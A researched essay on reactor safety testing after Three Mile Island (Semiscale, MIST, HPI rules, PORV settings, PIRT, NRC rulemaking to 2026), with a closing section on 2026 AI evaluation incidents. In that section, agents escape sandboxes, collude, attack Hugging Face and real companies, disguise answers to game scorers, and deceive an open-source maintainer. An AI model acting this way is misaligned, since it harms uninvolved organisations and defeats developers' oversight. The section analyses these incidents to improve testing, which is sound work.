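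The instruction to stop the pumps early is easier to defend than the mixed results suggest. In these tests, stopping them early led at worst to brief heating far below the limit, whereas stopping them late at Three Mile Island, after a long loss of water, led to the accident. But an early stop has a drawback in other accidents, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, when running pumps help operators cool the plant and lower its pressure. The NRC later let plants use criteria intended to distinguish a ruptured tube from breaks that call for an early stop, so that crews could keep the pumps running after a tube ruptured.

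### Two ways for the core to dry out

Once the pumps are off, a small break in the cold leg can uncover the core twice, for different reasons.

The first time comes within minutes, when there may still be plenty of water in the circuit. Between each steam generator and its pump, the pipe dips and rises again in a U. As the circuit drains, water stays in the bottom of the U and blocks the steam's path from the core, through the steam generator, to the hole in the cold leg. The core keeps making steam, so the steam pressure rises and pushes down on the water in the core and in the near side of the U.

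The space between the core and the vessel wall, called the downcomer, is open to the cold leg, so water pushed out of the core moves up there. The levels settle where the weights balance:

height of water in the downcomer − height in the core ≈ height in the pump side of the U − height in the steam generator side + any water still held up in the steam generator tubes

The water level in the core therefore keeps falling as steam pushes down the water in the near side of the U. The level is lowest when the steam reaches the bottom of the bend. Steam then breaks through and clears the water out of the pipe, which releases the pressure above the core and lets water return to the core from the downcomer.

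How far the core dries out before that happens depends on how much steam can bypass the blocked pipe through gaps between the top of the vessel and the downcomer. Engineers measure this path by the share of the normal coolant flow that passes through it. Loomis gives a range of 0.4 to 5 percent for commercial plants, and Semiscale covered 0.9 to 4 percent. At the low end, the water sank to the bottom of the core and the rods heated up, while at the high end the rods stayed cool during this phase. One test with a reduced bypass reached 552°C, against 387°C in a similar test with a larger one, although the team had also altered the top of the vessel in other ways.

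The second drying is slower. After the pipe clears, the core boils away water faster than HPI replaces it, until the pressure drops far enough for the core flood tanks to open. In Semiscale's later version, this drying was severe enough to heat the rods only in the 5 percent break. A larger break loses more water but lowers the pressure sooner, and a smaller one leaks little enough for HPI to keep up. From the trend in the results, Loomis thought a break of 6 or 7 percent might leave slightly less water than 5 percent did.

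When the emergency cooling worked normally, none of the breaks that Semiscale tested, from 0.4 to 10 percent, led to lasting overheating. A 0.4 percent break did when the team disabled all the pumps that can inject at high pressure. The operators released steam from the steam generators and opened the relief valve, which almost brought the pressure down far enough for the low-pressure pumps. The flood tanks stopped a first rise in temperature but ran empty before those pumps could inject. The rods were at 672°C when the team cut their power.

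The team also combined ruptured steam generator tubes with either a relief valve left open or the loss of all electrical power except the batteries. The ordinary recovery procedures kept the core cool in these tests. Mod-3 had been built to study the injection of emergency water into the top of the vessel, but in small breaks this injection made almost no difference, because nearly as much extra water ran out through the hole.

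### What the codes still got wrong

Some errors were easy to correct once there was a measurement. A standard formula for the flow of steam and water through an opening overestimated the flow through Semiscale's relief valve. Multiplying its result by 0.84 gave good agreement with the measured steam flow. Over the whole re-creation, the corrected formula also came close to the water loss that Larson and colleagues had calculated from the amount left. Earlier work on large breaks had needed the same factor.

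The re-creation also gave modellers a simple rule for when a rod heats up. At any given height in the lower three-quarters of the core, the rod's temperature began to climb when the water left in the core fell to a particular amount, even in tests with very different pressures and power levels. Near the top of the core the results scattered, perhaps because droplets carried up by the steam collected on the structures above and fell back.

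The harder problems concerned steam and water moving at different speeds. In the re-creation, Semiscale's pumps lost much of their force when steam made up about a fifth of the volume entering them, and they weakened earlier than the plant's large pumps seem to have. A code based on the small pumps' behaviour would therefore underestimate the flow of water through a full-size core and misjudge how much liquid the pumps delivered to the break. Six years after the accident, Loomis still wanted separate tests of how pumps handle a mixture of steam and water, how steam drags water up through the core, and how steam condenses in steam generator tubes while water drains down against its flow.

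He also listed very small breaks with weakened emergency cooling among the integral tests still to be done. Three Mile Island had been this kind of accident.

### A test facility for Babcock & Wilcox plants

None of these tests had shown how a small break develops in a reactor of the Three Mile Island design. Even after its alterations, Semiscale lacked that design's tall hot legs and straight-through steam generators. The ratio of water volume around the tubes to tube surface area was 2.7 times the plant's in one of Semiscale's steam generators and 5.3 times the plant's in the other.

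One of Loomis's conclusions shows why this mattered. He writes that if the steam generators in the re-creation had held water and released steam, condensation in their tubes could have cooled the core for thousands of seconds without the main pumps. That is probably true of Semiscale, where steam could condense in U-shaped tubes just above the hot legs. At Three Mile Island, the operators restored feedwater in the eighth minute, but the core still dried out.

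The Multiloop Integral System Test (MIST), the facility that Babcock & Wilcox specified, began operating at the company's research centre in Alliance, Ohio, in the mid-1980s. The NRC, the electricity industry's research institute, the plants' owners and Babcock & Wilcox shared the cost. MIST was full height, with about 1/800 of a plant's volume and electrically heated rods. Like the plants, it had two hot legs and four cold legs, so it could show the two sides of a circuit behaving differently.

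Its standard test was a leak just downstream of a main pump, the place that Babcock & Wilcox's analysts had overlooked until 1978. The hole was equivalent to one of 10 square centimetres, or about 0.01 square feet, in a full-size plant. Steam in the high bends stopped natural circulation, and the pressure rose until the circuit had drained far enough for steam to condense in the steam generators. The core stayed covered throughout, with HPI running.

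In 1977, Carlyle Michelson had worried about such an interruption. About eight years after the crew at Three Mile Island turned down the pumps, the MIST tests showed that a plant could pass through the interruption safely if the pumps stayed on.

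## How did procedures, codes and the choice of tests change?

The MIST tests came out well because the high pressure injection (HPI) pumps stayed on. In a power station, the crew decides whether to keep them on, and the NRC began changing its instructions to crews within days of the accident. In 1980 it adopted an action plan, and that November it issued NUREG-0737, which listed what plants had to do.

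### New analyses and a valve that opened less often

The Babcock & Wilcox plants shut down in the spring of 1979, and the NRC set conditions for their return to service. Owners had to analyse small breaks and base operators' instructions on the results. Each reactor had to shut down automatically as soon as the main feedwater or the turbine failed, rather than after the pressure rose. Each control room needed at least one operator who had practised the Three Mile Island accident on the manufacturer's simulator. That simulator could not reproduce the accident in March, but crews were training on a version of the accident about two months later, so missing data can't have been the only obstacle to simulating it earlier.

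The other manufacturers faced similar demands. Analysts now had to study smaller breaks than before, including those so small that the pressure stops falling or rises again. They also had to consider loss of feedwater, several simultaneous failures and operator errors. They had to check their codes against the accident and against integral tests in LOFT and Semiscale, revise their small-break models to match the results, and submit the new versions for approval. Plant owners then had to repeat their small-break calculations.

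The accident gave modellers data from a full-size plant of the right design, but nobody had measured the leak or knew exactly how much water the crew had injected, so a modeller could adjust either figure until the code fitted. The test rigs differed from the plant in size and shape, but the teams running them knew the size of the hole and the injected flow, and could ask for blind predictions.

The NRC also had the Babcock & Wilcox plants change the pressures at which the pilot-operated relief valve (PORV) opened and the reactor shut down:

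| | Before the accident | After |
|---|---|---|
| PORV opens | 15.5 MPa | 16.9 MPa |
| Reactor shuts down on high pressure | 16.2 MPa | 15.9 MPa |

Under the new settings the reactor shuts down first, which usually keeps the pressure from reaching the level that opens the valve. The valve stayed shut in all of the first 12 transients that would have opened it under the old settings. Twelve events are too few to give a precise rate, because a valve that opened in one such transient out of five would still have a 7 percent chance of staying shut through all 12. But even that rate would cut openings from about five a year in each plant to one. If the valve still stuck in 2 percent of openings, a plant could expect a stuck valve every 50 years instead of every ten.

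The change had drawbacks. The safety valves, which open at a higher pressure than the PORV's new setting, have no block valve behind them, so nobody can shut off one that sticks open. The NRC therefore asked owners to review the roughly 146 recorded PORV openings and estimate whether the new settings would have kept both kinds of valve closed. The lower shutdown pressure also meant more shutdowns. Engineers later calculated that restoring the old shutdown pressure would have almost no effect on how often the PORV opened, because the PORV's own setting would stay high.

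Owners of plants from other manufacturers also had to deal with the valve. According to the NRC's *NUREG-0737 Items II.K.3.1* (1983), a letter to the owner of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, they had to report what they had done to make a small break through a stuck PORV less likely, and show that it was enough. The NRC also considered making the block valve close automatically. *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability*, its review of both valves, reports that they had stuck open a number of times but that automating them would probably bring only small benefits.

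### Procedures that do not need a diagnosis

Before 1979, each emergency procedure was written for a particular accident. The crew had to decide from the instruments whether it faced a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), a broken steam pipe or something else, and then open the matching procedure. This approach failed if the crew guessed wrong, if two accidents happened together, or if nobody had written a procedure for the accident in progress. Three Mile Island had a procedure for a stuck PORV, but the crew believed the valve was shut.

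Under the action plan, manufacturers and owners rewrote the procedures around symptoms. Under the guidance for Babcock & Wilcox plants, operators watch whether the water in the circuit is safely below its boiling point and whether the steam generators are removing too little or too much heat. Crews at Westinghouse plants check a fixed list of safety functions, such as cooling the core and keeping enough water in the circuit, in order of importance, whatever the cause of the trouble.

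The symptom that would have mattered most at Three Mile Island is the subcooling margin:

subcooling margin = boiling point at the measured pressure − temperature of the water

In April 1979 the NRC told Babcock & Wilcox plants that once low pressure had started high-pressure injection (HPI), operators had to leave it running until either the low-pressure pumps had delivered a strong, stable flow for 20 minutes, or HPI had run for 20 minutes and the water in the hot and cold legs was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. If that margin later fell below 50°F, they had to turn HPI back on.

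The table applies the rule to a hot leg at 305°C, roughly its temperature in the first minutes at Three Mile Island.

| Pressure | Boiling point | Margin | Is the margin large enough to stop HPI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.3 MPa | 344°C | 39°C | Yes |
| 11 MPa, where HPI starts automatically | 318°C | 13°C | No |
| 9.3 MPa | 306°C | 1°C | No |

The margin was already too small when the pumps started, and it disappeared as the pressure fell. A crew following the rule would have left the pumps on however high the pressurizer level rose, even without knowing that the PORV was open. The rule is also right for a small hole in a cold leg or a ruptured steam generator tube. It is more flexible than Bert Dunn's 1978 rule because operators can meet the second condition at any pressure.

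Since the margin does not show how much water is left once it boils, the NRC also required plants to add other instruments for detecting a badly cooled core, such as thermometers above the fuel and gauges for the water level in the vessel. The rule increased a different danger. Cold water entering a vessel that is still at high pressure puts stress on the steel, which years of radiation may have made brittle. In a 1986 report on its research, the NRC lists work on this problem, called pressurized thermal shock, among its main achievements. This work led to a rule requiring owners to show that dangerous conditions would not arise during the plant's life, or to take steps such as reducing the vessel's neutron exposure. Procedures came to set both a lower and an upper limit on the margin.

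### Simulators for each plant

Before the accident, operators from many plants shared a few simulators, whose control panels often differed from those in their own plants. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to require candidates for operator licences to take part of their examination on a simulator of their own plant or an approved substitute. Owners had until 1991 to comply, and most built a full copy of the control room. Crews now practise responding to small breaks, stuck valves and failed instruments there, often without knowing which accident the instructor has chosen.

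A simulator with a full copy of the control panel solves only part of the problem that the Three Mile Island crew had. Its gauges show what the underlying model calculates, and an instructor may never notice an error in that model, such as the falling pressurizer level on Westinghouse's old simulator. Owners therefore have to compare their simulators with plant data and calculations, which works best for events that have already happened.

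### Learning from events that stopped short

Risk estimates such as WASH-1400 had ranked small breaks above large ones as a source of risk before the accident, and afterwards these estimates had more influence on the choice of research. An estimate depends on the sequences its analysts thought to include, whereas the NRC's precursor programme at Oak Ridge National Laboratory started from actual events.

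*Nuclear Safety* (1993), a journal that the laboratory produced for the NRC, describes precursors as events that went part of the way to severe core damage but stopped because the later failures did not occur. They may be equipment failures or rare events that start an accident. The staff read the incident reports that plants have to file and place each incident on an event tree. To estimate the chance that it would have ended in core damage, they treat the failures that happened as certain, keep the normal probabilities for the rest, and multiply along the branches. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is above about one in a million, and the NRC treats one in a thousand as significant.

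Davis-Besse makes a good test of the method. For the same stuck valve at full power, the rest of the path was the crew cutting HPI and failing to close the block valve. Abbott and his colleagues had estimated the chances of these two errors, assuming that three people judged independently:

0.027 × 0.125 ≈ 0.003

If one person decides for everybody, the figure is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Both figures are above one in a thousand, so on either assumption the programme would have marked the Davis-Besse incident as serious 18 months before Three Mile Island. But the calculation requires an event tree with a branch for operators turning off a working pump. Without that branch, an analyst might have scored the incident much lower.

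### Ranking phenomena with experts

A precursor may show which accident to study, but not what to measure. In the late 1980s specialists working for the NRC developed a procedure for this, the phenomena identification and ranking table, or PIRT. A panel of experts goes through these steps:

1. Choose a plant design, an accident and the purpose of the study.
2. Choose the result that matters, such as the highest cladding temperature.
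3. Divide the accident into phases and the plant into components.
4. List the physical effects that occur in each component during each phase.
5. Rank each effect by how much it influences the chosen result.
6. Rate how well existing data and codes cover it.

New tests should focus on effects that are important and poorly understood. The table below applies the steps to a severed cold leg and to a leak through the PORV in a Babcock & Wilcox plant. It is an illustration based on tests and calculations from 1979 and later, not the work of a panel. The result that matters is cladding temperature unless otherwise noted.

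| Effect | Importance in a severed cold leg | Importance in a leak through the PORV | Knowledge in early 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat stored in the fuel at full power | High | Low | Good |
| Emergency water bypassing the core | High | Low | Fair, after years of tests |
| Flow of steam and water through the opening | High | High | Poor for relief valves |
| Steam blocking the bend in the hot leg | Low | High | Poor |
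| Steam condensing in the steam generators | Low | High | Poor |
| Water rising in the pressurizer | Low | Low for cladding temperature, high for the crew's decisions | A few engineers understood it |

Research before the accident had concentrated on the first two rows. A panel that ranked the phenomena in a small break as well as a large one would have seen that this research was of little use for the small break. Even so, the first full demonstration of the wider method that includes the PIRT was for a large break in a Westinghouse plant. Analysts applied the method to a small break in a Babcock & Wilcox plant only later.

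The last row shows how the method can go wrong. If the panel ranks effects by cladding temperature and assumes that the pumps run as designed, the pressurizer level hardly matters and gets the same low priority it had before 1979. In 1978, a panel of the best thermal engineers might have filled in every cell correctly and still missed the effect that led the crew to turn down the pumps.

### Can experts find their own blind spots?

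A PIRT panel can rank only the phenomena its members think of, and people who have worked on the same problems for decades tend to think of the same things. This objection also applies to risk estimates and precursor studies, because someone has to draw their event trees.

Fuel research revealed an effect that nobody had listed. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, says that experiments in the early 1980s showed that used fuel pellets could crumble during a LOCA and settle into the ballooned parts of the cladding. Until 2006 no research had suggested that the fragments would come out through the burst cladding. In tests at Argonne National Laboratory that year, about one pellet's worth of fuel escaped, which seemed too little to matter. In April 2006 a great deal escaped during a test at the Halden reactor in Norway,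 on fuel that had released far more energy than plants normally allow. More than 40 percent of the fuel in that sample had turned nearly to powder.

Defenders of expert ranking can reply that a table at least puts the judgement on paper, where an outsider can find a missing row or a doubtful rank. When experts rate a listed phenomenon as poorly understood, they also have a reason to run an integral test, which may reveal something nobody had listed. The fuel research went roughly this way. After experiments revealed the effect, the NRC sponsored a PIRT panel on what the escaped fuel would do, and the panel's findings went into draft guidance.

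This reply is persuasive as long as the testing goes on. The experts thought of the panel after the surprise, and the table helped them organise the work that followed. The Halden test also went well beyond the fuel use that the NRC allowed at the time, and a programme limited to approved conditions would have had no reason to do that. To catch blind spots about people, the panel needs members from outside thermal engineering, such as operators and instructors, and it needs to consider a result that matters to them as well as cladding temperature.

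### Realistic calculations from 1988

Realistic codes also allowed the NRC to change its rules in September 1988. Plant owners could now replace the pessimistic assumptions of Appendix K with a realistic calculation, provided that they estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. In its guidance, the NRC considered a 95 percent probability high enough.

Many later methods do this by running the code repeatedly with the uncertain inputs, such as decay heat and the flow through the break, drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The number of runs comes from a short calculation. Suppose that 95 percent of all possible outcomes lie below some temperature. The chance that 59 random runs all stay below it is

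0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

With about 95 percent confidence, the hottest of 59 runs is at least as hot as 95 percent of possible outcomes. If that run stays below 2,200°F (1,204°C), an analyst can claim to have met the limit at that level of confidence.

The statistics are sound, but they cover only the uncertainties that the modeller included. If the code has no formula for an effect, all 59 runs leave it out. They also leave out the possibility that the crew turns off the pumps, unless someone makes that a random input.

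Realistic calculations also help the people who write procedures and program simulators, but that was not the main reason for the change. In its 1986 report the NRC said that the planned revision would remove unnecessary operating limits on plants and improve efficiency without reducing safety. It also admitted that experience at Three Mile Island had shown earlier rules on hydrogen to be wrong for severe accidents, and said it had since required additional hydrogen controls in some types of containment building.

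### Did the lesson reach beyond small breaks?

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking coolant had corroded through the thick steel, leaving only the thin stainless steel lining to hold the pressure. Engineers knew that boric acid corrodes steel, and the plant had evidence of leakage, but neither the owner nor the NRC had expected damage on this scale. A rupture there would have caused a loss-of-coolant accident at the top of the vessel.

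The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was further from what planners had expected. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, whose defences were designed for less than half that height. It disabled nearly all the emergency generators, and the cores of three reactors melted. The owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres. As with Dunn's memos, the company had the information before the accident but had not used it to protect the plant.

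Fukushima also exposed a weakness in procedures based on symptoms, which spare the crew from diagnosing the accident but still depend on instrument readings. Two of the three reactors also lost battery power, so the crews had no readings of pressure or water level, and they wired car batteries to the instruments to restore some of them. In Unit 1, the restored gauge showed water above the fuel when the core was already uncovered.

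Japan had its own regulator, so the Fukushima accident provides little evidence of how well the American reforms worked. The American response suggests that regulators had learned something more general, because the NRC ordered plants to have portable pumps and generators ready for a long loss of power, whatever its cause. It also made them recalculate their earthquake hazards, and it reports that the results changed noticeably at some sites.

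Such measures still tend to follow the event that showed the need for them. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) discusses two rules for accidents beyond the design basis, one covering a total loss of alternating current and the other a failure of the reactor to shut down. The committee writes that these rules grew out of operating experience with reactors cooled by ordinary water and reflect those reactors' weaknesses. It adds that analysing the same events is necessary for new designs with other coolants but may not be enough.

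### The cooling rule in late 2026

The 1974 limits on temperature and oxidation were still in force in late 2026, although research has undermined part of their basis. Experiments on used fuel showed that cladding that has absorbed hydrogen in service can become brittle within those limits. In 2016 the NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft rule to address this, and the commissioners returned it for more work in April 2024. The NRC also received a petition to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with limits on the share of fuel rods that burst, 1 percent in small breaks and 10 percent in large ones. It denied the petition in July 2025, as PRIA's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025) reports.

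On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a much larger revision of its reactor rules. One part revives a 2010 draft that would have ended the equal treatment of all break sizes. For a pressurized water reactor, the dividing line would be the size of the largest pipe attached to the main loop, usually the pressurizer surge line. Owners who chose the new rule would analyse breaks up to that size as they do now. Larger breaks would count as beyond the design basis. Plants would still have to be able to cope with them, up to the double-ended break, but the analysis could use realistic values without a safety margin, assume that outside electricity was available and no extra component had failed, and rely on equipment not classed as safety-related.

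A surge line typically has an inside diameter of 10.1 to 11.2 inches (26 to 28 cm), giving an opening of 0.56 to 0.68 square feet. That is 75 to 95 times the area of the PORV's opening and about 14 to 17 percent of a cold leg's cross-section. A 21.7 percent break in Semiscale still followed the slow pattern of a small break, so the full requirements would continue to apply to almost the whole range of small-break behaviour. This nearly reverses the priorities of the 1970s. The NRC also states that stuck-open valves and blown seals cause leaks more often than failing pipes do, and that all such leaks would fall below the dividing line.

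The line rests on expert judgement. In the 2000s a panel estimated how often pipes would break, and for pressurized water reactors a frequency of one in 100,000 reactor-years corresponded to breaks of 6 to 10 inches. The NRC staff then moved the line up to allow for uncertainty and for causes the panel had not considered. The NRC recently checked the estimate with its own specialists and two members of the original panel. Asking the same people again is unlikely to reveal something they all overlooked, but the NRC also calculated crack growth with a newer code and compared pipe damage before and after 2005. Neither check gave a higher frequency of large breaks. The NRC would not apply the line automatically to newer reactor designs, because the panel had not studied them.

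The proposal also has a drawback for small breaks. If the large break no longer limited reactor power, some owners could raise it, and a more powerful core gives off more decay heat in every accident. The NRC acknowledges that higher power could increase risk and would allow only small increases. It also expects some changes to make plants safer, because owners could adjust equipment to suit the smaller, more likely breaks.

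Draft guidance that accompanies the proposal uses frequency to decide which starting events belong in the design basis. Events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years would need the traditional pessimistic analysis, and events expected less often than that but at least once in a million would need a more realistic one. Rarer events would need no analysis unless another rule required it. Before 1979, a PORV stuck open in a Babcock & Wilcox plant about once every ten years, a thousand times the upper threshold, so nobody could have excluded it as too rare. But the thresholds cover only starting events and don't determine which operator actions the analysis must include.

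The committee supported the overall approach, but warned that removing detailed requirements must not "inadvertently introduce new safety vulnerabilities". Another provision would let owners with an approved programme for checking their models change some calculation methods without prior NRC review. The NRC, which is losing staff, would then depend more on owners' judgement of their own codes. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

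The committee will probably have less to do. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a rule published on 17 November would end the reviews of NRC safety research that the committee conducts every three years. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive.

The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a schedule from February, listed 23 November 2026 as the publication date for the final version of the large revision. By July the chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review it around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. There was no sign of a final rule by late November. The new cooling rule would be voluntary, so some plants may keep using the 1974 limits after it takes effect.

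## What do AI test suites cover, and what have they missed?

The companies that build the most capable AI models also start their safety testing from a list of things that could go badly wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test new models for a few dangerous abilities before release. Many of these tests now use agents, models connected to tools such as a command line or web browser so that they can work through long tasks on their own. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI testing body each reported that agents had targeted real organisations or people during tests of their hacking ability.

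### How developers choose what to test

A developer usually starts with a threat model, a description of how a model's abilities could lead to harm. In a common example, a criminal with little training uses a model to break into a power company's computers. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that scenario becomes realistic, and finds or builds a test to check whether a model has reached it.

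OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model that can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target counts as High. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help counts as Critical. One of OpenAI's tests of this ability is ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack.

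According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. Requiring that a risk be measurable keeps the list practical but excludes dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. OpenAI puts less understood dangers on a second list of "research categories", for which it is still developing threat models and tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, notes that the document contains very little about the tests themselves. Readers have to look for them in system cards, the reports that companies publish with each model.

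The table lists the risks in three company frameworks and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

| Framework | Risks it names |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI that improves itself. Research categories include long unsupervised work, undermining safeguards and deliberately failing tests |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (rewritten February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model itself, automated research |
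| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research. At an exploratory stage: reasoning that could help a model undermine human control |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control |

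The EU code is the most explicit about risks outside its list. Signatories must follow a structured process for identifying other risks of similar scale, and their testing must include open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour. Under the three companies' own frameworks, each company decides when to add a risk. All three have signed the code, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published an account of how its practices match the code and a Californian law on frontier AI.

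### Agents that broke out of a test

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents. According to its technical report, published in August, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access, and fetched the software it needed from a shared internal service. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure everything the models could do. The set-up relied on agents being unable to reach the internet or each other, and on every task having a solution.

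All three assumptions were wrong. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Agents working on them looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave messages for one another on the shared service. The 198 tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

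In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of its live systems and copied private code.

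The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Either way, the agents wanted a passing score, and they could probably have got one without attacking anyone. They worked out early on how to produce the correct answers, but spent most of their effort disguising where the answers came from because they assumed that the scorer would check. As far as the investigators know, it did not. The investigators' evidence is limited because they had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

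Hugging Face noticed first and disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring flagged other suspicious activity by the agents, and a day later staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

OpenAI could have found out much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs. In May, agents in training had left notes for one another and reached the internet through the same shared service, and an internal team had seen some of this. An alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They took it offline, repaired the flaws they knew about and resumed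 cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

### A simulation that was connected to the internet

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model, Claude, had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations.

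In the tests, an agent had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to its instructions, everything was a simulation and Claude had no internet access. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

In four runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the last one, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

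Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the work of making models act as their developers intend. The false instructions support that view, because a model told it is in a simulation has some reason to treat a real company as part of it. But they don't explain every run. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and it carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. Only the research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the milder interpretation, although it published the details that count against that interpretation.

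The earliest of these attacks happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them, nor had the two victims Anthropic managed to reach. Spot checks would have been of little use, since reading 500 of the transcripts at random would have given about a 2 percent chance of finding any of the six.

### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access because, as its *Incident Report* explains, a human attacker could also download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI ran 122 attempts at simulated networks with seven models. In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

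Most of these actions were part of a single Mythos 5 agent's long attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when somebody challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it says that several cases came close to harm and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

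Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers are too small for a reliable comparison, especially because later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left behind.

AISI had expected the agents to use the internet only to fetch tools. It had not told them to leave real people alone because it thought models with alignment training did not need such instructions. It had accepted the risk for earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within the permitted limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

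The behaviour began on 25 July, and nothing was monitoring the test itself. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped the tests within an hour.

### Were these risks already on the lists?

Most of the frameworks cover cyber attacks, and all of them cover loss of control or something close to it, so developers had anticipated this general kind of harm. OpenAI had even designed its network restrictions to stop unauthorised traffic from agents. According to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cyber is the only category in OpenAI's framework that triggers safeguards against misalignment, so OpenAI had connected hacking ability with the danger of a model acting against its developer's wishes.

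But a framework can list a harm while the tests cover only some of the ways it can happen. The three tests measured what a model could do, mostly with a view to how a human attacker might misuse it after release. The harm came from what the agents chose to do during the test, before release and with no attacker involved. ExploitGym counted successful attacks but did not score whether an agent stayed within its task.

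This also meant that developers examined one of their listed dangers where they had the fewest protections. OpenAI says that research workloads often lack the safeguards it uses in products. In its preliminary experiments after the incident, agents running with the product's instructions and software attacked infrastructure outside their task less than a hundredth as often as agents without them. Anthropic acknowledges that a test can seem low-risk when all its scenarios are fictional. Three organisations separately relied on similar reasoning, so it is hard to blame the problem on one careless team.

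The July incident surprised some specialists. One of the three outside investigators titled an essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and described the incident as "a major warning shot". OpenAI had less excuse for being surprised, because some of its staff had seen agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet six weeks earlier. As at Babcock & Wilcox after Davis-Besse, the failure by July had more to do with poor follow-up of a known problem than with a gap in the tests.

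### What the tests did catch

The tests have also worked as developers intended. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Less than two weeks later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that result and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs.

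In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that tests look only at ability, because the problem was the model's conduct and OpenAI found it before release. But this came after the summer's incidents, and OpenAI had by then built an evaluation of whether agents attack systems outside their task. The case is good evidence that a developer can catch a failure it has learned to look for, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would have caught this one in June.

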